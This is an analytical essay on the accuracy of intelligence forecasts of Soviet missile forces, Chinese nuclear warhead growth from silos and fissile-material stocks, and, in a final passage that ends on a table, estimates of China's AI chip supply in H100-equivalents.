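The figures for what the Soviets built come from Parkinson and Potter for 1961 to 1963, Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) for 1967, and Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) for 1970. Podvig's total leaves out some older missiles, so the last score in the table should be slightly lower. The US defence secretary made the February 1962 forecast, and the others come from NIEs.

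| Forecast made | For | Launchers forecast | Launchers built | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 35–50 |
| February 1960 | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 | 6.6–9.2 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 | 3.8–4.9 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 91 | 1.6–3.3 |
| February 1962 | mid-1967 | 350–650 | 570 | 0.6–1.1 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,254 | 0.3–0.6 |

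The scores for February 1960 improve with each year, but the error in number of launchers grew. The forecasts were 136 to 196 launchers too high for mid-1961 and 259 to 359 too high for mid-1963. A score as extreme as 50 is possible only because the Soviets had built almost no launchers.

### The missile gap

American fears of a "missile gap" grew from a late 1957 forecast by intelligence agencies that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, finds no solid evidence behind this number. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers for the attack that analysts expected. When the bombers did not appear, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs"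 and kept the 500.

Kaplan also describes how the assumed Soviet aim had supported the estimate of bomber production. Air Force analysts believed that the Moscow plant built the Bison in batches of ten, the number the Soviets needed to reach the expected force on time. CIA economists studied tail numbers in photographs taken by American attachés and found endings such as 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The production dates also left too little time to build the missing aircraft. The economists concluded that the batches contained five aircraft, which halved the estimate of output. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other beliefs, including those about Soviet intentions.

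By 1959 there was some evidence that the Soviet missile programme was also slower than expected. In November 1958, a panel of outside experts had predicted that the Soviets would test 20 to 30 more ICBMs by the following July. According to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviets had tested only 15 more when the panel met again in late August. The panel decided that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. But it still thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in operation by late 1962, so the slower testing had barely changed its upper estimate.

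In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no missile gap. He explained that intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told senators a week later that the change also reflected better evidence. The new forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

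Much better evidence arrived over the next year and a half. In August 1960 an American satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. That October a missile exploded at the Soviet test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a new type, the SS-7, and tests in early 1961 confirmed this. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs, but warned that the Soviets would eventually have many.

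The agencies still needed photographs because, as Bird and Bird point out, only coverage of every potential launch site could prove that the Soviets had not deployed ICBMs widely. By the summer of 1961 the satellites had covered enough of the country to show that many suspected sites had no ICBMs or were at an early stage of construction. In September the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to 10 to 25 launchers. This was still several times the real number, but the error was now at most 21 launchers.

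The agencies wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, when the Soviets had decided to wait for a better missile. The agencies had calculated the forecast from assumed plant output, but no plausible correction to that output would have made the forecast accurate. Halving it would have given 70 to 100 launchers in mid-1961, and the agencies would have had to cut it by at least 97% to reach the four actually deployed.

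The estimate was based on production, but it also depended on a mistaken belief about what the Soviets wanted from this missile. The Air Force's forecast of 640 launchers for mid-1963, seven times the real number, relied more directly on an assumption about Soviet aims.

The missile gap also looks different if shorter-range missiles are counted. Wohlstetter notes that the United States underestimated the missiles facing Europe and Asia by roughly as much as it overestimated ICBMs. With the 250 shorter-range launchers forecast in 1960, the agencies' forecast for mid-1963 comes to between 600 and 700 launchers of all ranges. By October 1963 they had identified 675 shorter-range positions, which together with 91 ICBM launchers makes 766. The agencies were wrong mainly about which missiles the Soviets would build first.

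### Wohlstetter's count of the 1960s

Penkovskiy's warning proved correct. The Soviets had about 200 ICBM launchers in 1964 and 1965, 570 in mid-1967 and more than 1,250 in 1970. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, used this growth to challenge the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response.

Wohlstetter searched the defence secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972 for every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers. He found 51 that he could check by mid-1972 and compared each with the official estimate of what the Soviets had deployed by the date the forecast covered. He left out short-term forecasts that did little more than predict the completion of launchers already begun.

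He preferred these reports to the NIEs because they contained precise numbers and the secretary used them to justify American programmes. The secretary had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the NIEs, which should have made underestimates less likely. But the actual force exceeded the top of his range in 42 of the 51 cases, and the middle in 49.

The table gives the average forecast as a share of the real force:

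| Soviet force | Number of forecasts | Low figure | Middle | High figure | Middle, counting only new growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 | – |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | – |

The last column separates prediction from observation. Suppose a rival has 300 launchers in operation and 200 under construction. An analyst forecasts 700 in four years, and the rival ends up with 1,100. The forecast is 64% of the real total, but the analyst could already see 500 of those launchers and predicted only 200 of the other 600, or 33%. Wohlstetter made this adjustment for missiles, allowing seven months for information to reach the secretary. On average, the Soviets added three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine-launched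 missiles as forecast.

Launchers already under construction were much easier to forecast. Wohlstetter found that estimates for these were on average only 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine-launched missiles. The large errors were in forecasts of launchers the Soviets had not yet begun to build.

He blamed the underestimates partly on an American idea that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack. The main error was about requirements, because officials assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would not try to match the larger American force. Some observers also misjudged production. When construction paused temporarily, they thought the programme was levelling off, although bad weather or preparations for a new missile could also have caused the pause.

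Steury's introduction to part of a CIA collection of estimates gives a similar explanation, that the agencies did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Khrushchev had paid for nuclear forces partly by cutting conventional ones, but the leaders who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both. He fell in the same month that the agencies made their October forecast, so a projection based on his priorities was already out of date.

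Steury adds that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. The later error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force because the force had grown so much. The errors in individual forecasts can differ more in size. The October 1964 range was 554 to 854 launchers too low for mid-1970, while the February 1960 range was at most 359 too high. But the later shortfall was 44–68% of the actual force, while the earlier excess for mid-1961 was at least 3,400%.

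### Objections to Wohlstetter's period and measure

Wohlstetter's search began in 1962, just after the missile gap disappeared. If he had started two years earlier, it would have included some of the worst overestimates of the Cold War. He regarded the gap as a brief exception, and thought officials sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated and were occasionally right. An article in The New York Review of Books by a former special assistant to President Eisenhower looked at 20 years of forecasts and concluded that overestimates were the rule. But its author conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated missile silo construction in the late 1960s, when the Soviets were installing more than 250 a year.

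Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected to the measure in a reply printed with the second part of the study, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. A missile's threat also depends on its accuracy and on whether it carries several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target (MIRVs). In 1970 the American defence secretary said the Soviets could have MIRVs by mid-1971 if they chose the most ambitious approach, but the Soviets first deployed them in 1974. An analyst could therefore underestimate the number of missiles and still overestimate what they could do.

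They also criticised Wohlstetter for leaving out anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, recalled in another reply that the agencies had once forecast about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. If Nitze remembered correctly, the forecast was more than 80 times too high, a worse error than in the forecast of ICBMs for mid-1961.

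These objections limit Wohlstetter's conclusion but do not overturn his figures. He showed that the defence secretary's forecasts of missile and bomber numbers were usually too low in this period. That is enough to disprove the claim that Americans always overestimated, though Halperin and Stone denied that any serious analyst had made it. It does not establish that Americans underestimated Soviet military power as a whole.

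According to one interpretation, American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviets could develop a new weapon, such as the hydrogen bomb or the ICBM. Once the weapon existed, they expected mass production too soon. When mass production did begin, they were surprised by how long it lasted. The ICBM forecasts fit this pattern well, so analysts could both underestimate and overestimate the same weapon within a decade.

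### Team B and the accuracy of Soviet missiles

By the 1970s American intelligence knew the number and types of Soviet ICBMs well, and the main dispute was over how accurate the missiles were and why the Soviets were improving them. In 1976 the government gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to the same intelligence as the agencies and asked for an alternative assessment. According to Podvig, a prominent view in its report was that the Soviet programme showed Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. Later National Intelligence Estimates attributed to the Soviet Union the goal of being able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war.

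The panel also challenged the agencies' estimate of missile accuracy. Podvig compared the American estimates of circular error probable (CEP), which is smaller for a more accurate missile, with figures from Soviet records:

| Missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with MIRVs, estimate of 1974 | 470 metres | 650–700 metres |
| The same missiles, estimates after 1976 | about 400 metres | 650–700 metres |
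| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles, and after Team B they overestimated it by more. The new estimate made only a small difference by itself. But in October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions, apparently several years before the agencies had expected such missiles. The agencies then credited these missiles with an accuracy that the Soviets did not achieve until they deployed newer ones in 1988.

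Such differences greatly affect the threat to a protected silo. Suppose a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy the silo, and every warhead works. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63% chance and two have an 86% chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances are 32% and 54%. In 1981 the agencies thought two warheads per silo could already destroy 75–80% of America's Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991.

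Podvig's evidence is stronger on capability than on intention. Soviet officers testified after the Cold War that they had not sought a first-strike force, and the planners had chosen missiles in hardened silos to be able to retaliate after an attack. But greater accuracy, which is useful for attacking silos, was a main goal of the improved versions. The poor test results show that Team B's view of Soviet aims was a poor guide to what the missiles could do, although they do not show what the designers wanted.

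Team B's argument about Soviet aims is an example of estimating from assumed requirements. The overestimate of Soviet missile accuracy is harder to classify, because it began as a technical mistake the agencies made before the panel met, and the panel then made it worse.

### Modernisation and the procurement plateau

Forecasts of Soviet warheads were sometimes much too high as well. According to Podvig, the Soviets were adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s, and some intelligence projections put the number as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. His figures for each type of missile imply about 3,160 warheads in 1976 and about 6,450 in 1985.

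A simple projection from production rates would have been much closer. Adding the observed 500 a year to the 1976 figure gives 7,660 for 1985, 19% too high. To reach 14,000, the Soviets would have had to add about 1,200 a year, more than twice the observed rate. An analyst might have had good reasons to expect some acceleration, since the Soviets were still developing new missiles, but the projection would have shown how much acceleration the higher forecast required.

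*Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, the CIA's April 1989 evaluation of its record, found that the agencies had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise these forces. Comparing only the total number of missiles could miss this kind of error. Podvig's figures show that the number of Soviet ICBMs barely changed between 1980 and 1990, and that the Soviets were slow to retire old types. In 1985 they had 420 missiles, or 30% of the force, of a type that had entered service in 1971, and they still had 326 in 1990.

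An analyst can overestimate modernisation by assuming that a rival will replace each old missile as soon as a new one is ready. This is an assumption about production, because it determines how many new missiles the analyst expects the rival to build each year. It may also be an assumption about requirements, if the analyst thinks the rival needs the new missile urgently. The overestimates of Soviet modernisation therefore probably involved both kinds of assumption, with the rate of replacement as the immediate error.

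Some later forecasts are hard to score because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before their target dates. In the mid-1980s, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict* forecast that the Soviets would replace nearly all their intercontinental missiles and bombers by the mid-1990s. An estimate from about the end of 1988, released by the CIA, gave a similar forecast for the late 1990s, with mobile launchers and other mobile platforms making up well over half of the force. By 1990, types that had entered service since 1985 made up only 31% of Soviet ICBMs, which suggests that replacement was behind schedule.

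The CIA also took until the early 1980s to recognise that Soviet spending on new weapons had stopped growing in the mid-1970s. For years it had assumed that the earlier growth had continued. This was a production-side error, and such errors accumulate unnoticed. If an analyst assumes growth of 4% a year and purchases are actually flat, after seven years the estimate of annual purchases will be 32% too high and the estimate of total purchases over the period will be 17% too high.

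When weapons purchases level off, the change can be hard to recognise because the stock keeps growing. The number of Soviet ICBM warheads roughly doubled between 1976 and 1985, so an observer who counted only the total could easily have believed that production was growing too. Analysts had to compare the additions from one year to the next to detect the plateau.

### What the scores cannot settle

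Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts are far from independent, because successive defence secretaries made them about the same few Soviet forces, often for overlapping years. If the forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of being too high or too low, the chance of finding no more than two of the 51 above the real figure would be less than one in a trillion. If they amount to four independent forecasts, one for each type of weapon, the chance that all four would be too low is one in 16. If a single belief about Soviet aims influenced all of them, they amount to little more than one case.

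Any comparison of the two methods rests on only three broad episodes, all concerning one country: the missile gap, the build-up of the late 1960s and the modernisation of the 1970s. Many of the same agencies worked on all three and reacted to their previous mistakes. Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged the later underestimates. So a tally of errors from these episodes cannot give a reliable probability that the next forecast will be too high.

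A rival's reactions can also change the outcome after the forecast. Nitze explained that the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles partly to overcome the large ABM system it expected the Soviets to build. In his account, the Soviets then dropped the ABM role of one system because it would not work against so many warheads. If he was right, the forecast may have described Soviet plans reasonably well, and the American response helped make it wrong. A chapter in CIA's *Watching the Bear* points out that a forecast can also help bring about the threat it describes.

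Wohlstetter warned against assuming that a country always reacts to a rival's expected buildup by building more weapons. The United States, for example, decided not to build a heavy missile defence for its cities because of the prospect of more Soviet missiles. To tell a bad forecast from a rival's change of plan, historians therefore need evidence of what the rival intended when the forecast was made, as well as the later count of weapons.

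Accuracy scores also don't measure the consequences of being wrong. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who invented the phrase "missile gap", argued that the United States should have insured itself against the gap even though it turned out not to exist. He thought about 30% of informed people in the intelligence agencies still feared a gap in October 1960, and considered that too great a risk of national destruction. A government can accept this argument for buying more protection and still want a forecast of the most likely number.

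Hindsight makes it harder to decide which method caused an error. A critic who knows that the Soviets built only four launchers by mid-1961 can blame the plant schedules, because the forecast came from them. Another can blame the assumption that the Soviets wanted many SS-6s, because the schedules would not have mattered without it. It would be fairer to have several people independently classify each forecast by method, using only its text, before they look up the result. If they disagreed about a forecast, it should count as a mixture of the two.

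## Estimating the growth of China's nuclear arsenal

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. The most widely quoted forecasts come from the US Department of Defense's annual unclassified report to Congress on Chinese military power. The newest edition available by November 2026, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), put the stockpile in the "low 600s" of warheads through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030.

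### The Pentagon's changing forecasts

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the earlier figures. It is the latest Nuclear Notebook on China from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that estimates nuclear forces from public sources.

| Pentagon report | Present stock | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2035 |
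|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | – | about double | – |
| 2021 | – | up to 700 | up to 1,000 | – |
| 2022 | over 400 | – | – | about 1,500 |
| 2023 | over 500 | – | over 1,000 | – |
| 2024 | over 600 | – | over 1,000 | further growth, no number |
| 2025 | low 600s | – | over 1,000 | – |

The Pentagon's 2020 forecast soon proved far too low. *China Has Enough Fissile Material to Double Warhead Stockpile, Pentagon Says* (Leone, 2020) reported that the Pentagon expected China's stockpile to double over ten years. The Pentagon's own count had roughly doubled by 2022. The forecast of 700 warheads for 2027 could still come true. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China had about 620 in early 2026, so it would need some 80 more in two years.

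Earlier American forecasts had been too high. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have over 460 warheads by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's eventual count for that year.

According to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024), the figure of 1,500 warheads for 2035 came from extending recent growth. Going from 400 warheads in 2022 to 1,500 in 2035 takes about 85 a year, close to the rise of roughly 90 a year in the Pentagon's counts between 2020 and 2022.

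The Pentagon left the figure out of its 2023 report and has not used it in the two since. The count was still rising by about 100 a year in 2023, and the same method would have given 1,700, so disappointing counts do not explain the omission. One possible reason is a shortage of material, since the Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China would probably need to start making new plutonium this decade. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* reports that the Pentagon still expected growth until at least 2035, so the omission was not a retraction. Journalists kept using the figure, and Breaking Defense (2025) called it China's "projected maximum".

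### Extending recent growth

The simplest production-based projection adds a constant number of warheads each year to the current 620. The result depends on which years the analyst uses to measure the rate.

The Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal grew by 100 warheads a year from 2020 until the recent slowdown (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) puts the stockpile at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 now, an average increase of closer to 50 a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

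| Warheads added each year | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (SIPRI's estimate for 2025) | 720 | 820 |
| 50 (average since 2019, Zhang's figures) | 870 | 1,120 |
| 100 (Pentagon's estimate for 2020 onwards) | 1,120 | 1,620 |

To reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year. According to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2026 that China planned to add about 400 warheads over five years, or 80 a year. Either rate is about four times the rate SIPRI estimated for 2025.

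The evidence for the slowdown is thin. The Pentagon published a count of "over 600" in December 2024 and later gave "low 600s" for a period that ended that same month, so the two counts are at most a year apart. One slow year could reflect a pause between two missile types, or the anti-corruption purge that removed the leaders of China's missile force in 2023. The Pentagon has not published a count for 2025.

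The present stock is also less certain than the agreement on about 620 warheads suggests. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count from the forces they can see only if they assign up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. SIPRI's figures are not an independent check, because they come from findings its authors publish in the Nuclear Notebook. If China had made none of those 160 warheads, the stock would be about 460 and growth since 2019 would average only about 25 a year. Any projection from the growth rate therefore depends on an assumption about the warheads assigned to the silos.

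### Filling the silos

Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Satellites can count the silos, but not the warheads that China means to put in them. An analyst who assumes that China will fill every silo is working from a requirement:

**future stock = present stock + (silos filled × warheads per missile) − warheads already counted for those silos**

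With 620 warheads today, 160 of them already assigned to the new silos, and no change in the rest of the force, the totals are:

| Silos filled | One warhead each | Two warheads each | Three warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 620 | 780 | 940 |
| 320 | 780 | 1,100 | 1,420 |

China is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile. One version can carry up to five warheads, so filling the silos would add between 30 and 150 warheads.

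The case for one warhead per silo is fairly good. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles of the DF-31 family, and Kristensen and colleagues assign one warhead to each missile. At a parade in September 2025 China displayed a canister marked "DF-31BJ", and the J probably stands for the Chinese word for a well, which the Chinese military uses for silos. But the general in charge of American nuclear forces suggested in 2023 that one DF-31 model could carry several warheads, although US Air Force intelligence had listed it as carrying one. The Pentagon has also reported that China may be considering silos for a larger missile, the DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads.

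An estimate of China's arsenal depends as much on China's motive as on its missiles. Zhang, a Harvard specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons, argues that Chinese leaders mainly want enough warheads to survive an American first strike and get past American missile defences. If survival is the main worry, even an empty silo is useful, because an attacker who cannot tell which silos are loaded has to target them all. If missile defence is the main worry, putting several warheads on each missile makes more sense.

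A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a requirement is to its assumptions. Suppose Chinese planners want 50 warheads to arrive after a first strike that destroys 90% of their force, and expect defences to stop a fifth of the rest. They need 50/(0.1 × 0.8) = 625 warheads. If they come to believe that the strike would destroy 95%, they need 1,250. Zhang therefore expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds, which analysts cannot learn from photographs of Chinese silos.

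The silo method also doesn't show when the silos will be filled. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that China had 550 intercontinental launchers, 50 more than a year earlier, and 400 missiles, the same number as before. According to UNIAN, American intelligence thinks China may have up to 700 of these missiles by 2035. Reaching 700 would mean adding about 30 a year.

### Dividing the fissile material

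A nuclear warhead needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Modern warheads generally use both, so whichever runs out first is the binding constraint:

**most warheads possible = the smaller of (plutonium ÷ plutonium per warhead) and (HEU ÷ HEU per warhead)**

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), including the material already in warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from behind* (2018) gives margins of error of 0.6 tonnes for the plutonium and 3 tonnes for the HEU. The Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* calculated that 3,000 powerful two-stage warheads would take 9–12 tonnes of plutonium and 45–75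 tonnes of HEU, or 3–4 kilograms of plutonium and 15–25 kilograms of HEU each.

| Material | Needed per warhead | Warheads from the central estimate | Warheads with the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 3–4 kg | 725–967 | 575–1,167 |
| HEU | 15–25 kg | 560–933 | 440–1,133 |

The existing arsenal rules out the lowest figures. If China has 620 warheads and 14 tonnes of HEU, it can be using at most about 23 kilograms in each. For 1,000 warheads, it could use at most 2.9 kilograms of plutonium and 14 kilograms of HEU in each, slightly below the FAS ranges. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless think the present stocks could support roughly 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would be easier if many of the new warheads are smaller than those in the FAS calculation, or if the actual stocks are near the top of their margins of error.

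Checking warhead claims against estimates of China's plutonium has a good record of catching wild overestimates. A Georgetown University project's claim of 3,000 Chinese warheads would have required at least three times as much plutonium as IPFM thinks China has. Arms Control Wonk (2009) used a leaked American estimate of 1.7–2.8 tonnes of plutonium to dismiss an earlier claim of more than 2,000 warheads.

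But the method can also make a forecast too low. In 2020 the Pentagon thought China had about enough material to at least double its number of warheads. Doubling would have brought the total to just over 400. China passed that number within two years and has since reached about 620, with no known production of new weapon-grade plutonium. The Pentagon may have underestimated the original number of warheads or the stock of material, or overestimated how much material each warhead needs.

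That last possibility is hard to exclude. IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* dates the end of production to the 1980s. NSI's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* describes how Zhang, who made that estimate, relied on former plant workers and on the politics of nuclear power at the time. Two Russian authors got a much larger total by assuming a more powerful reactor that ran for longer. NSI's researchers found problems with the Russian numbers, but also thought Zhang's assumptions about the final years of production should be re-examined. If the plutonium stock were 50% larger than IPFM's central figure, the maximum number of warheads it could supply would rise to between about 1,090 and 1,450.

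### New plutonium and uranium

The ceiling applies only if China makes no more material for weapons. China has built two CFR-600 reactors, which are fast breeders that can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium faster than they use up their fuel. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the pair could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 83 to 110 warheads at 3–4 kilograms each. If China used all of it for weapons from the start of 2028, it could make another 660 to 880 warheads by the end of 2035. Adding these to the central range of 725 to 967 gives 1,385 to 1,847, so 1,500 would be possible if China also had enough HEU.

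Weapon-grade plutonium would come mainly from the blanket, a layer of uranium around the reactor core. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's plutonium production for nuclear weapons* explains that operators can remove the blanket after light irradiation, when the plutonium is most suitable for weapons and fairly easy to separate. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium.

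China also has a growing supply of civilian plutonium. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, calculates that a pilot plant may already have separated 4–5 tonnes. China's first larger plant, which seems to have started by mid-2025, could separate about 2 tonnes a year. This plutonium is reactor-grade and less suitable for warheads, but the supply would soon be several times as large as the military stock.

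Uranium is unlikely to limit the growth of China's arsenal for long. Zhang (2026) reports on IPFM's website that China finished three large enrichment plants between December 2025 and April 2026, and that they were expected to start as early as late 2026. They would bring capacity to about 16 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. China's power reactors would need about 14 million in 2030 if the country meets its building plan. The new plants have an obvious civilian purpose, but they would leave some capacity to spare.

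Some inputs therefore affect the forecast more than others. Assuming three warheads per missile instead of one adds 640 warheads once all the silos are full. Assuming 100 new warheads a year instead of 20 adds 400 by the end of 2030 and 800 by the end of 2035. Assuming 3 kilograms of plutonium per warhead instead of 4 raises the ceiling by about 240 warheads, less than a few years of full production from the two breeder reactors would add.

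### Are the forecasts too high or too low?

Critics who think the forecasts are too high usually start with plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Strategic Command Sounds Questionable Alarm on Chinese Nuclear Buildup* calls the limited stock of weapon-grade material the most important constraint on China's expansion. The breeder reactors may not remove this constraint, because China insists that they are for civilian use and Russia supplies their fuel and technology under a ban on military use of the plutonium. Some experts also consider such reactors a very inefficient way to make plutonium.

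The strongest claims about China's growth also fail on arithmetic. President Trump said in November 2026 that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). The American stockpile is about 3,700 warheads. To match it in ten years, China would need 11–15 tonnes of plutonium and would have to add about 308 warheads a year, three times the fastest rate the Pentagon has estimated.

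Other analysts think China has capacity that the published forecasts leave out. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how a slower rate of production could result in what the Pentagon calls a "massive nuclear expansion". The two are compatible if China is building silos and missiles faster than warheads, but he is right that the Pentagon did not explain how it expects the pace to recover. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that FAS has underestimated Chinese warhead technology. Better designs might need less material, which would raise the number of warheads China could build.

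Zhang belongs to neither camp, since he considers parity with the United States out of reach but also thinks fissile material limits China less than people often assume. NPEC's *How much nuclear weapons material might China make* presents an earlier projection of his that civilian plants could give China material for thousands of additional bombs by 2030. This projection describes capacity; China would still have to divert the material and manufacture the warheads. Satellite images do show expansion at the sites believed to make plutonium cores and assemble weapons.

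Several observations could narrow the disagreement. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the first breeder reactor was probably still in testing and the second still under construction. But Zhang wrote in November 2026 that, according to Chinese sources, the first had passed its full-power test some time earlier and the second had probably begun trial operation that autumn. If he is right, the second could be connected to the grid in 2027. Analysts cannot tell from the heat of the cooling water which reactor is running, because the two share an outlet. Even knowing that both were running would tell analysts little about weapons unless they also learned that operators were removing the blankets early and reprocessing them separately.

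Steam at the reprocessing site is also limited evidence. Kobayashi (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation*, found regular emissions from January 2026, which suggest that the plant is working but do not show what fuel is inside. China could help reduce the uncertainty by resuming its reports on civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it stopped after declaring 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016.

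Kristensen and colleagues searched images of the silo fields from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. This doesn't disprove the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 loaded silos, since satellites can miss loading that happens between passes. A loaded missile may also carry no warhead. The researchers think China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 on missiles. A flight test of a silo-based missile with several warheads would be more informative than another loaded silo, because it would bear on the largest uncertainty in the silo calculation.

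The Pentagon's next counts will provide a simpler test. At a steady 76 warheads a year, China would have about 770 at the start of 2028. If the count for that date were still below 700, China would need to add more than 100 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Anyone who still defended the forecast would then have to identify the new source of material or the faster assembly line that made that rate possible.

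## Counting a rival's AI chips from supply

Analysts usually estimate how much AI a rival can develop and run by counting its AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads, and that China is level or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Chips are also easier to count than research ideas, because a handful of companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and report their sales to investors, and somebody has to manufacture, ship and install every chip.

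A supply-side estimate adds up the chips that a country or company could have obtained from every source. This is hard for China because some chips enter the country illegally, and Chinese companies rent others located abroad.

### A common unit and what it leaves out

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count would mislead. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022:

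**H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)**

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 950DT, from China's Huawei, can perform about half as many, so 100,000 of them count as roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by arithmetic speed ignores memory. A chip has to fetch data before it can calculate, and when a model is writing an answer, fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, rates the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at answering users. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which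 convert to only 224,000 H100e, though an analyst could reasonably count them as 1.5 million for answering users.

The unit also leaves out the network that connects the chips and the software that runs on them. Epoch AI reports that on the same Nvidia hardware, one software package produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip and another produced 9,228. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not finish, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei connects many more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does, which may partly make up for each chip being weaker.

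### ChinaTalk's count

In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, whether they owned it or rented it.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
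| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

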